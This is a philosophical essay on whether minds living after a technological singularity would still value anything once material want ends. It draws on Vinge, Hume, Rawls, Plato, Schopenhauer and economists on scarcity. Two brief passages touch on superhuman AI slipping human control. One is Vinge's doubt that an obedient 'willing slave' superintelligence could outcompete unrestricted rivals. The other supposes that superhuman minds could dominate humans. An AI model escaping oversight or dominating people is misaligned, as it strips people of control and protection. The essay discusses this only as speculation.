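# Would post-singularity beings have values? Value after the end of material want

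## What the question asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which greater-than-human intelligence is created and change then becomes too fast or too strange for earlier humans to follow. People who take the idea seriously often expect it to end material want as well, since machines cleverer than any engineer could presumably produce food, housing, medicine and equipment very cheaply. People now care about many things because they are hard to get, easy to lose, or useful for getting something else. Minds that lived after the singularity and lacked nothing might have none of these reasons for caring. It is unclear what, if anything, they would care about instead, and whether a person today could tell.

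### Vinge's singularity

The current idea of the singularity goes back to *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper by a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Others had used the word earlier, including Stan Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, however fast, rather than to the arrival of minds greater than human ones, which Vinge considered essential.

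Vinge's argument draws an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can try out a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. Vinge added a feedback loop from I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

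Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster, and would presumably care about roughly what humans care about. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say how. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. Vinge believed that thinking about strongly superhuman minds would give the best guesses about the later world, but there is much less reason to presume that those minds would care about what humans care about.

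Abundance and superhuman minds could each arrive without the other. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In the future he sketched, computer hardware grows very powerful and then levels off, and nothing ever "wakes up". People probably see the period as a golden age, although it is also the end of progress. They would still face some of the same puzzle about what to care for. Superhuman minds could also exist while many humans stayed poor. The puzzle is fullest when there are both superhuman minds and abundance.

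### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did so. Among those he invited was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who that year pulled apart three claims that people had been making under the one word:

- technological change will become extremely rapid;
- superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than human ones, will come into existence;
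- the world after that point is unpredictable from where we stand.

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term in the literature and identifies three major groupings, which it credits to Bostrom: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and a "prediction horizon". Replying to commentators in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his point to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that progress after it would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. This is a weaker position than many of his readers had heard, since neither claim is about speed and "less understandable" is considerably weaker than "unknowable".

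Any of the three claims could be true while another was false. Superintelligence might arrive gradually over two centuries, or it might arrive quickly and behave much as people had expected. Speed mostly doesn't matter to the question about values, because a society that took two hundred years to fill up with uploaded and artificial minds raises the same puzzle as one that took two months. Superintelligence matters more, at least for the stranger cases. The strongest form of the unpredictability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about a post-singularity world. If that were true, there would be no answer to look for, but whether to believe it is disputed.

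*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) judges that, as of September 2026, AI had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, though newer systems were probably approaching it. The group of 22 behind the paper includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

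### Who the beings are

A post-singularity being is any mind living after the singularity, not only a superintelligent computer. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one of them, the computer that is "awake", doesn't involve people. In the other three, large networks might wake up together with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could fairly be called superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. Some people would presumably stay as they are, and they count too.

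One of the three kinds of being to consider is the **unmodified human** living in machine-made abundance. An example is a former bus driver with an ordinary brain, whose house, meals and medical care all come from machines, and whose labour nobody has any reason to buy. Vinge imagined the servant such a person might have, a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He doubted that anyone could build it. He thought that rules strict enough to keep it obedient would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and that human competition would favour the rival.

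Another is the **modified or uploaded human**. An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to carry on that person's memories and character. An uploaded violinist, for example, might run at a hundred times her old speed and be able to copy herself or turn down her stage fright by changing a setting.

The last is the **artificial mind**, which did not start as any particular person. An example is a system that engineers built to balance a continent's electricity grid, with no childhood and no ancestors that ever went hungry. Such minds need not be superhuman. Vinge expected many uses for automation at about the human level, some of it self-aware and working inside larger minds. Some of these minds might only process signals, and he thought they would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human-like, but so single-mindedly dedicated to their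 task that a person like them would have been put in a mental hospital in his day.

The kinds blend into one another. Vinge noted that one of his wishes might be to become one of the gods who served him. But they have different starting points. The bus driver has a psychology that evolved among hungry, mortal, competing animals. The violinist starts with the same psychology but can alter it. The grid system has whatever its makers and its training gave it, whether or not the makers intended it. An argument that people need struggle in order to care about anything could be sound for the bus driver, doubtful for the violinist and irrelevant to the grid system.

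### The terms, in a kitchen

A woman cooks in a restaurant for wages on weekdays, and when she gets home she cooks because she has to eat. On Sundays she makes slow, complicated stews for pleasure.

Material want is the lack of goods that one needs or desires, such as food, shelter, health or equipment. A woman is in material want if her cupboard is empty, or if she has nothing to cook on. Scarcity, as economists use the word, means that having more of one thing requires having less of another. If her cupboard were always full, she would never lack food, but she would still have only one Sunday afternoon, and she could not spend the same hours both cooking a stew and walking with her sister. Scarcity can therefore remain after material want ends, and how much would remain is partly a question for economists.

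To value something is to care about it and treat it as a reason to act, feel or choose. A woman values cooking if she gets up early for the market, minds when the sauce splits, and picks a flat for its kitchen. A sudden craving for crisps that she would be glad to be rid of can also move her to act, but it does not mean that she values crisps.

A thing has instrumental value if it leads to something else of value, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. At the restaurant, the cook works for wages, which pay her rent. At home in the evening, she cooks to have dinner. On Sunday she cooks for pleasure, which could mean that she values the cooking itself or only the feeling it gives her. Suppose someone offers her a pill that produces exactly the feeling she gets from an afternoon at the stove. If she would take the pill instead of cooking, then cooking was only a means to the feeling,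 which has final value for her. If she would refuse the pill because she wants to be cooking, then cooking itself has final value for her.

Suppose a machine pays her rent and makes her dinner. She no longer needs to cook for money or food, but her reason for cooking on Sundays seems unchanged. This is the simplest ground for expecting people to go on valuing things in a world of plenty: abundance removes instrumental value and leaves final value where it was. The argument is too quick, though, because she may have come to love cooking only because she once had to do it, and part of her pleasure in the stew may come from the fact that her guests could not easily have got it elsewhere. Someone who had grown up with the machine might never have discovered anything in cooking to love.

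### Three questions

"Would post-singularity beings have values?" sounds like a single question, but the word "value" can refer to an attitude that someone has or to the worth of a thing, and asking what we could recognise is different again. It helps to ask separately:

1. Would such beings value anything?
2. Would we recognise what they valued?
3. Would anything be good or bad *for* them?

These questions can have different answers for the same being. Imagine a machine that runs a kitchen long after anyone has needed a cook. It adjusts the heat until the sauce comes right, drops other tasks when a sauce begins to split, and chooses its suppliers accordingly. An observer could easily tell what it was trying to do. Suppose also that it has no experiences. Many people would then say that nothing, not even a ruined sauce, can be good or bad for it. On that view the answer to the last question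 is no, even though the machine's aims are plain. The machine *values* good sauce if caring only requires that a consideration steadily guide what one does and chooses. If caring requires feeling, the machine only behaves as though it valued something.

In the opposite case, the woman herself has been uploaded and has edited away all her interests but kept the capacity for pain. She pursues nothing, so an observer has nothing to recognise. A fault that left her in agony would still, on most views, be bad for her. (Some would reply that hating the agony amounts to valuing its absence, in which case she had one value left.) One of Vinge's whale-like signal processors might also care intensely about something, and fare well or badly as a result, without any human finding out what it was.

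Much disagreement arises because people are answering different questions on this list. Someone who says that life after the singularity would be empty may mean that the beings living then would stop caring, or that they would care a great deal and still have lives that were not good for them. Evidence about what motivates them bears on the first claim but can't settle the second by itself, because the second depends on a theory of what makes a life go well.

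### What "recognisable" could mean

The second question itself divides into three. One is whether we could *identify* the being's values as values, that is, tell that it cares about something and say roughly what. Another is whether its values *overlap* with ours, so that it cares about some of the things people care about, such as friendship, knowledge or a good dinner. The third is whether we could *endorse* its values, that is, approve on reflection of a life led by them.

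A value can pass one test and fail another. A desire for revenge is easy to identify, and most people have felt it, so it overlaps with human values, but many people refuse to endorse it. Suppose, by contrast, that the grid system cares about holding the current at exactly fifty cycles a second for its own sake. Engineers could easily identify that value from the system's behaviour. People care about a steady current too, but only because of what they can run on it, so as a final value it has no human counterpart. Whether people would endorse it probably depends on its effects. They might approve of it if it were harmless, but not if the system took power from a hospital to keep the frequency exact.

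People must identify a value before they can approve of it, but two sets of values can overlap without anyone noticing. Two uploaded minds might trade gifts of data thousands of times a second, out of something very like the cook's wish to feed her guests. A human watching the traffic would see only noise, but would be wrong to report that these beings had no values like ours.

Some of the tests would also be easier to fail than others. We would need an argument about the limits of human understanding to show that post-singularity beings would have no values we could identify, but to show that they would have none we could endorse, it might be enough to point out that people today cannot endorse all of one another's values.

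## What would still be scarce, and which moral rules depend on scarcity

Even if machines ended material want, many things that people compete for would still be scarce, and competition for some of them might get fiercer. This matters for morality because some philosophers have held that certain moral rules, above all those of property, exist only because goods are scarce.

### Why cheap goods do not end trade-offs

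In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek disputes the view that prices and money would become obsolete in a "post-scarcity" society, where the goods that meet human needs are so abundant that they are free to everyone. He traces the idea of such a society to an influential line of thought in Silicon Valley, with roots in science fiction such as *Star Trek*. Korinek argues that any price above zero reflects a trade-off, which is what economists mean by scarcity, so a good can be cheap and abundant but still scarce. For example, a hundred million dollars spent on training an AI system cannot also be spent on relieving hunger in Africa.

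Korinek adds that prices cannot all fall relative to one another. Suppose a household robot and a small building plot both cost £50,000, and the robot's price then falls to £500 while the plot's price stays the same. The plot used to cost as much as one robot and now costs as much as a hundred. In the same way, computers, robots and human labour might become cheap relative to housing, energy and food. The former bus driver could then own many machines and still struggle to pay for land to live on.

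It does not follow that land must become ruinously expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into the automated good. Whatever people do not spend on the automated good, they divide in a fixed proportion between land and the general resource. The total rent on land is then

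rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX),

where M is the total stock of the general resource, qX is the amount that goes into the automated good, and β/γ measures how much people care about land compared with the general resource. Rent therefore rises only if spending on the automated good falls. Suppose that automation halves the price of a meal. If people then eat half as many meals again, they spend a quarter less on meals and have more left to bid for land. If they eat three times as many, they spend more on meals than before and land gets cheaper. Song concludes that a good is abundant when spending on it shrinks towards nothing, which a low price alone does not guarantee. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and states that the proofs still need a final manual check, but this particular formula takes only a line or two to verify.

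Abolishing money would not remove the problem. Song considers a scheme that hands out points instead of cash, and notes that such schemes change who has a claim to the fixed good but not how much of it there is.

### What stays limited

The clearest cases are positional goods, whose worth depends on others having less of them. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. Similarly, a race has only one winner no matter how many people enter, even if new shoes make every runner twice as fast.

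Fred Hirsch's own definition was wider than this. Donald Hirsch, in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, quotes it as covering whatever is scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and whatever suffers from crowding when more people use it. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that this is far too broad. One of Fred Hirsch's main examples was college education: as degrees became common, employers began to ask for them in jobs that had once needed only a high school diploma. But a degree provides knowledge as well as an advantage over other applicants, and one student's knowledge of chemistry is no worse because her neighbour has it too. Machines could also relieve much crowding, perhaps by building another beach when one is too full or by giving an upload a simulated beach to herself, but they could do nothing comparable for someone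 who wants to be first.

Originals and particular places are limited for another reason. Korinek points out that people can copy the *Mona Lisa* almost perfectly and still care which one is the original, partly because the original is scarce and therefore a mark of status. In *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, a reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Hibbard (2012) likewise expects land on Earth and paintings by Vermeer to keep a price. He expects the same of influence over public decisions, such as how to regulate the motives of superhuman machines. Influence is strictly positional, since doubling everybody's votes gives nobody more say. The law can create scarcity too. Korinek notes that a patent can keep a medicine out of many people's reach even when the medicine costs almost nothing to make.

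Other people's attention could also remain scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as abundance meets more needs, people will turn from seeking usefulness to seeking status, and verified human involvement will become a luxury. People already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them. Korinek also expects some demand for human therapists, childminders, footballers and priests, but he thinks much of it may fade, because insisting on a human will mean giving up more quality as machines improve. It is therefore more certain that human attention will stay limited than that people will keep wanting it. Uploads might loosen even that limit, since a friend who wanted the violinist's company could have a copy of her, if he accepted that as her company.

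The things that would still have a price are not necessarily the things that beings would value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) observes that an abundant digital good can bring immense benefit at a price near zero, while a scarce or monopolised input can be expensive and make people worse off. Similarly, breathing is important even though air is free in most places.

### Physical limits and the arithmetic of growth

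Matter and energy set a limit on everything else. Minds that ran on computers would need energy, much as people need food, however good their technology became. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper about why we see no alien civilisations, estimates how much computing a very advanced civilisation could ever do. The estimate starts from Landauer's limit, the physical result that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

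Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and his co-authors calculate that a civilisation could get up to 10³⁰ times as much computing out of the same energy by waiting. But the temperature eventually levels off slightly above absolute zero, so erasure will always take some energy. Computers can erase fewer bits by working reversibly, which means keeping all their intermediate results and then retracing their steps. They would still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory, so a finite stock of energy allows only a finite number of these operations.

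The supply of matter is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation could reach about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg of matter with probes travelling at half the speed of light, and about 2 × 10⁵² kg with probes travelling at 99% of it. Most of that is dark matter, which may be useless for building anything.

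Steady doubling would use up even these enormous quantities surprisingly fast. One kilogram doubled ten times becomes 1,024 kg, and after 176 doublings it becomes roughly 10⁵³ kg, a common rough estimate for all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a similar calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, in which a one-kilogram computer would reach its theoretical limit within about 250 years if performance kept doubling every two years.

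Hanson puts the doubling time of the present world economy at roughly fifteen years. If the use of matter doubled at that pace, one kilogram would become 10⁵³ kg after 176 doublings, or 2,640 years. At growth of 1% a year, it would take about 12,000 years. Better estimates of the amount of matter would hardly change these times. If the universe held a thousand times as much, the extra would last ten more doublings, or 150 years at the faster rate.

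Spreading through space cannot keep up with exponential growth either. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that has been expanding for t years can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years, and the volume of that sphere grows with t³. Between the thousandth year and the two-thousandth, the volume grows eightfold, while an economy that doubled every fifteen years would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰. The volume grows at a rate of 3/t per year, which falls over time. If matter were spread evenly, a population growing at a steady 1% a year would outgrow its territory from the year 300 onwards, and each member's share would shrink. Unenumerated's *staving off cosmic malthus* (2009), a blog post that credits the argument to Hanson and Sandberg, concludes that the present era of exponential growth must end.

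The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Hanson, arguing at Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. He asked why everyone could not preside over a simulated utopia, provided that people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones. In a reply that Caplan reproduced in Econlib's *robins atoms* (2009), Hanson calculated that ten thousand years at the present growth rate would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Caplan responded by imagining a universe that contains one person and one very good virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god.

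Caplan's example shows that a being could have everything it wanted while using very little matter. But every simulated paradise needs some computing, so it doesn't follow that wants, or the number of gods, could grow forever. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that value is finite, even if it is defined much more broadly than economists define it, unless our present physics is badly wrong.

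If N beings each want an amount d of energy or matter, there is enough for everyone only while N × d stays below the amount available. Once that amount stops growing, N × d has to stop growing too. For unmodified humans this is a remote worry. The sun gives off roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and if ten billion people shared that equally, each would get about two thousand times what all of humanity uses now. Uploads could reach the limit much sooner because they could multiply so easily. If the violinist and all her copies each made one new copy a year, there would be more than eight billion of her after 33 years.

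Desires might stop growing of their own accord. Sandberg and his co-authors suggest that civilisations with bounded wants could stay at home and eventually be satisfied with local resources. Hibbard, on the other hand, expects that at least some people would want ever more "intelligent matter" to enlarge their own minds, and it would not take many of them to use up any finite supply. Beings who lived in *lasting* plenty would therefore have to be beings whose numbers and desires had been brought under some kind of control. They might value moderation, or they might merely obey someone who enforced it. (Whether restrained populations could hold out against unrestrained ones is a separate question about competition.)

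### Hume's golden age

In the eighteenth century David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry*, worked out what plenty would do to morality. He imagined that nature supplied every person with whatever "his most voracious appetites can want, or luxurious imagination wish or desire". Nobody needs clothes or houses, nobody farms or sails, and people spend their time on music, poetry, contemplation and friendship. By "justice" Hume meant chiefly the rules that settle who owns what and that make people keep their agreements. He claimed that nobody in such a world would ever have thought of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

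1. Justice has merit only because it is useful to society.
2. Property rules are useful because, without them, people would suffer by having their goods taken.
3. In the golden age, a person whose goods are taken can stretch out a hand and get others just as valuable, so nobody suffers.
4. Property rules would therefore be useless in the golden age.
5. Justice would therefore have no place there among the virtues.

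Kindness and friendship would still have a point if nothing were scarce. Hume thought that amid abundance every social virtue except justice would flourish and "receive tenfold encrease".

Hume supported the argument with cases from ordinary life. People leave air and water in common even though nothing is more necessary, and they do the same with land where it is fertile and inhabitants are few. In some countries where water is scarcer than land, people may own water but not land. Similarly, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* remarks that fresh air and clean water raised no question of fair distribution before the industrial revolution. Hume also pointed out that after a shipwreck, or in a besieged city dying of hunger, no one thinks it a crime to seize what they need to survive, whoever owns it. So the rules of property apply when goods are neither abundant nor desperately scarce.

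Hume thought that a change in people's characters could make justice useless too. If goods were as scarce as they are now but everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, people would have no use for property or promises. He saw something close to this in families, especially between husband and wife. At the other extreme, a good man who fell among violent ruffians, with no law to protect him, could only arm himself and look to his own safety.

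A critic who believes that people deserve what they make can resist the first step, saying that it wrongs a potter to walk off with her vase even if a machine hands her an identical one a second later. Hume answered that writers on natural law, whatever principles they begin with, always end by appealing to the convenience and needs of mankind. His challenge to find some other foundation for property has force, but it does not prove that there is none.

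### Rawls and the circumstances of justice

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, built his theory on Hume's account of the conditions under which questions of justice arise, which Rawls called the "circumstances of justice". He said that his own summary added nothing essential to Hume's. The objective circumstances are that many people live together on one territory, under moderate scarcity, with powers similar enough that none can dominate the rest. The subjective circumstances are that people have different plans of life and make conflicting claims on what is available. Without these circumstances there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life or safety.

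For Rawls, moderate scarcity means that the benefits of cooperation "fall short of the demands men put forward". Scarcity in this sense is relative to demand, so a society a million times richer than ours would still be in the circumstances of justice if its members' demands had grown as much, or if they all wanted the same lakeside plot.

Becoming unselfish might not end the conflict either. Rawls said that disputes about justice would not occur in an association of saints who agreed on a common ideal, but that the ideals of saints and heroes can be as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests. For example, one entirely unselfish mind might want to preserve the Moon as it is, while another might want to turn it into a telescope for the benefit of all, and there is only one Moon. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, goes further and argues that justice might still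 apply among morally flawless people.

The singularity might also end the rough equality of power that Hume thought justice depends on. He considered rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concluded that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. Rawls's condition that no one can dominate the rest suggests a similar gap in his theory. If superhuman minds had that much power over the bus driver, then on Hume's account he would keep his house only as long as they were kind. This could be a warning about the future or a reason to reject Hume's theory. Hume observed that Europeans had been tempted to imagine such a superiority over American Indians, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" in dealing with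 them.

### Which values would lapse

Hume's argument is about property and promises, but one can ask of any value whether its point depends on people lacking something.

| Value | In a world of plenty | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Lapses for replaceable goods, stays for the rest | Taking a loaf would harm nobody, but taking a plot of land would |
| Thrift | Changes | Saving food would be pointless, but saving energy would not |
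| Charity | Changes | Nobody would need alms, though people could still need care |
| Honesty | Stays | Rich people also rely on what others tell them |
| Friendship | Stays | A friend is more than a source of supplies |
| Fairness about status | Stays and probably grows | Machines cannot produce more first places |

Property would survive in more places than the golden age suggests. Hume's third step requires a replacement that is *just as valuable*, and a grandmother's ring or an original Vermeer has none. If someone uploads a copy of the violinist's mind without asking and sets the copy to work, she still has everything she had before, but most people would say that she has been wronged, and perhaps the copy has too. A rule against this resembles a property rule but does not depend on scarcity.

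Thrift might take an unfamiliar form. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation that leaves its energy untouched for billions of years until the universe has cooled, which would be thrift on a larger scale than any before it. Charity is a difficulty for Hume's claim that the other social virtues would increase tenfold amid abundance, since much of what we now call kindness consists of supplying what someone lacks. Among people who lacked nothing material, kindness would have to consist mostly of things like patience, comfort and time.

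Honesty would still matter in a world of plenty. Hume grouped promises with property, but he justified keeping promises by the need for mutual trust, and he thought universal benevolence, not plenty, would make them unnecessary. A man with all the food he needs can still be let down by a friend who promised to come to his concert. Plenty would remove some motives for lying, such as financial gain, but leave others, such as vanity and shame. Friendship depends even less on scarcity, although friendships that grow out of mutual help might be harder to start.

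Fairness about status is the hardest case for Hume. His golden age gives everyone whatever they could wish for, but if two of its poets each wish to be the best poet alive, at least one must be disappointed, however much is produced. They would need rules about judging and cheating, and perhaps about how the winner may treat the loser. Hume's inhabitants seem to have no such wishes, and when he turns to the golden age of the classical poets, he says that avarice and ambition were unknown in it. That version gets rid of property partly by changing people's desires, which machines that only made things cheap would not do.

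Hume is probably right that abundance would make rules of justice useless for bread, chairs and most of what shops now sell, but wrong if he meant that such rules would vanish altogether. Even for bread, the virtue may survive after the rule has lost its use. A person can be brave without ever meeting danger, and someone who has never needed to leave another's loaf alone might still be disposed to do so if bread became scarce again.

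## Whether value is only the satisfaction of a want

Hume expected plenty to make one virtue useless and leave the rest in good health. An older line of thought threatens everything that anyone values:

1. To value something is to desire it.
2. A being can desire only what it lacks.
3. A being that had everything it wanted would lack nothing.
4. Such a being would therefore value nothing.

Ending material want would not give beings everything they want, since a person with plenty of food can still want to win a race. But if the argument is sound, the more beings got of what they wanted, the less they would have left to value. It is easier to attack the claim that valuing is only desiring than the claim that beings desire only what they lack, which distinguished philosophers have defended since Plato.

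### Plato on wanting what one has

In Plato's *Symposium*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1925), Socrates questions the poet Agathon after Agathon's speech in praise of Love. They agree that Love desires its object, and Socrates asks whether Love has that object while desiring it. Agathon says probably not. Socrates thinks this is necessarily so, because people desire only what they lack. He gives the examples of a tall man, who cannot wish to be tall, and a strong man, who cannot wish to be strong.

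People do say they want what they already have. A healthy man, for example, may say he wants to be healthy. Socrates answers that the man is healthy now whether he wishes it or not, so he must mean that he wants to stay healthy, and he does not yet have his future health.

This answer makes it much harder for anyone to have everything they want. A woman whose machines give her enough food today can still want enough tomorrow, and she would run out of such wants only if her supply were secure for ever. Wants also conflict. *The Therapy of Desire*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, points out that people often want not to want what they want, so getting everything would tear them apart. The cook who craves crisps and would like to lose the craving is a mild example. Beings with nothing left to desire might therefore be rare even in a very rich world.

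The gods in Plato's dialogue are beings of this kind. Socrates says Diotima of Mantinea taught him that the gods are happy and that happiness consists in possessing good and beautiful things. Love lacks such things, so he is not a god. He is a spirit halfway between gods and mortals, the child of Resource and Poverty, who schemes for what is beautiful and keeps losing what he gets. On Diotima's account, good things are still good when someone has them, and having them makes the gods happy. The passage therefore supports the claim that a being without lacks has no desires, but not the claim that nothing is of value to such a being. It leaves unclear why the gods would ever *do* anything. Agathon had said that they contrived the world from a love of beautiful things, which is hard to understand if they already had them all.

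Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, defends the "death of desire principle", which holds that a desire ceases once the person takes its object to be actual. The principle is a modern relative of Plato's claim, and Lauria lists Aquinas, Descartes, Hobbes, Locke and Sartre among its earlier adherents. In Lauria's example, Sam is gazing at Niagara Falls and says he wants to see Niagara Falls. His companion Mary is baffled, because he is already seeing them. Sam might want to *go on* seeing them, but that is a different desire.

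In Plato's version, desire depends on what a person lacks, while in Lauria's it depends on what the person believes they lack. Lauria's fits the facts better, because the bus driver will want food if he thinks his larder is empty, even when it is full. Lauria's version also implies that a being could lose its desires by wrongly believing that it had everything.

Not everyone accepts the principle. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, relate an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A politician wants to be the first female president of the United States, and she wins the election. She knows she has won, and it seems natural to say that she still wants to be president. She would choose the office again and would be upset to lose it, but she no longer longs for it. Whether she still "wants" it seems to depend on whether the word means longing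 or being in favour of something in any way.

### Schopenhauer on pain and boredom

Arthur Schopenhauer, a German philosopher of the nineteenth century, went beyond Plato by describing what remains when desire ends. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. All willing springs from a lack.
2. To feel a lack is to suffer.
3. Satisfaction removes the lack, and the willing stops with it.
4. A person who has nothing to will finds existence empty, which is boredom.
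5. Life therefore swings between pain and boredom, and a person with no unmet wants would be left with boredom.

Beer's *Schopenhauer* summarizes the philosopher's view that pain is essential to life and, if it cannot enter in any other form, comes as boredom. If that is right, machines that gave people everything they wanted would only replace one kind of suffering with another.

Not every felt lack is a form of suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She finds her lack of tea unpleasant but the thought of tea pleasant. If the kettle is already on, she may well enjoy the wait.

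Someone with no wants would also not be bored, because a bored person is restless and wishes that something would interest him, which is itself an unmet want. Schopenhauer could reply that striving is part of human nature and continues even when people run out of things to strive for. That may be true of humans, but it is a claim about creatures with a particular psychology. It gives no reason to expect boredom in the grid system, which had no history of striving when its makers switched it on.

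The most damaging exception is Schopenhauer's own. He held that the purest joy in life comes when people step out of their daily concerns and become, in Beer's words, "disinterested spectators" of life, as they can when they look at a painting or listen to music. Someone absorbed in this way is neither in want nor bored. Schopenhauer thought that for most people such states were brief and only an occasional consolation. Still, if they happen at all, pain and boredom are not the only possibilities, and how long a mind could stay in such a state depends on how the mind is made. (Bernard Williams later argued that an endless life would become boring, but his argument turns on character and time more than on the satisfaction of wants.)

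### Appreciating what is already there

Schopenhauer's exception points to a second way of caring about things, which is to appreciate them, or be glad of them while they are there. The first way is desire, in the sense of feeling a thing's absence and wanting that absence to end.

Oddie's chapter in *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) shows how different these attitudes are. Moe and Joe are competing for an Olympic gold medal. Over a crackling loudspeaker, Moe hears that he has won, and he is delighted. In fact Joe has won, and when Moe finds out, he can no longer delight in winning, though he can still wish that he had won. To delight in something, a person must believe that it is so. Under the death of desire principle, that same belief rules out desiring it, so getting what one wants would end the desire just as delight becomes possible.

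Wanting and liking also differ in how they relate to a thing's absence. Lauria and Deonna report an argument by Olivier Massin that wanting something goes together with being averse to its absence. A man who wants to wear a hat, for example, cannot be indifferent to going without one. But he can like cheesecake without minding if there is none. So a being could like many things without feeling deprived when any of them was missing.

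A defender of Plato might still suspect that appreciation is really a form of desire. A woman listening to a symphony is already hearing it, so she cannot simply want to hear it, but perhaps she wants it to continue, as listeners often do. Yet she may enjoy the last chord more than anything before it, even though she knows that nothing follows it and would not want the orchestra to hold it for an hour. When she does want the music to go on, it is because she finds it beautiful, so her appreciation explains her desire. Music is a difficult case, because a melody sets up expectations and then meets them, and some of the pleasure may consist in satisfying many small wants that the music itself has created, so the colour of the evening sky is a clearer example.

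Suppose a man sits with an old friend while she reads. He already has her company, so he isn't longing for it. He does have what Lauria and Deonna call a standing desire for her to be well, like Romeo's lifelong desire that Juliet fare well, which exists even while he sleeps and shows itself whenever she suffers. Plato would say that this desire is directed at the future. We can test that by supposing the man learns, from a source he cannot doubt, that his friend will be well for as long as she lives and that they will never lose touch. He now has nothing left to want for her, but it would be very strange if he stopped loving her. He would probably feel relieved and go on enjoying her company.

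Finally, suppose a woman reads that rescuers have pulled a child out of a flooded river in a country she has never visited. She is glad. She had no desire about this particular child, since he was already safe when she first heard of him. Even if the news satisfied a general desire for children to be safe, her gladness is not relief from a lack she had felt. It also has nothing to do with what she herself has or needs, so a being with no unmet wants of its own could feel it too.

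A person can also value something without desiring it. Lauria and Deonna describe a clinically depressed Othello who still judges that Desdemona's well-being is good but can no longer bring himself to desire it.

These cases suggest that the original argument uses "desire" in two senses, and that neither sense makes both premises true. If desire means felt lack, it is plausible that nobody desires what they know they have, but false that valuing is the same as desiring. If desire means any favourable attitude, valuing may well be a kind of desire, but people can desire things they already have.

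Beings who lacked nothing might still not appreciate anything. They might need some experience of lack first, just as the cook may have come to love cooking only because she once had to do it. Whether they could appreciate things without that experience depends on how minds come to value things, which the meaning of the word "value" does not settle.

### Three theories of what is good for someone

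Whether a satisfied being's life would be good for it is a separate question. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for someone for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains "good for" with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

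A being can value something that does it no good. A woman might care that a forest on the other side of the world survives after her death. She will never know if it does, and many people would say that its survival makes her own life no better.

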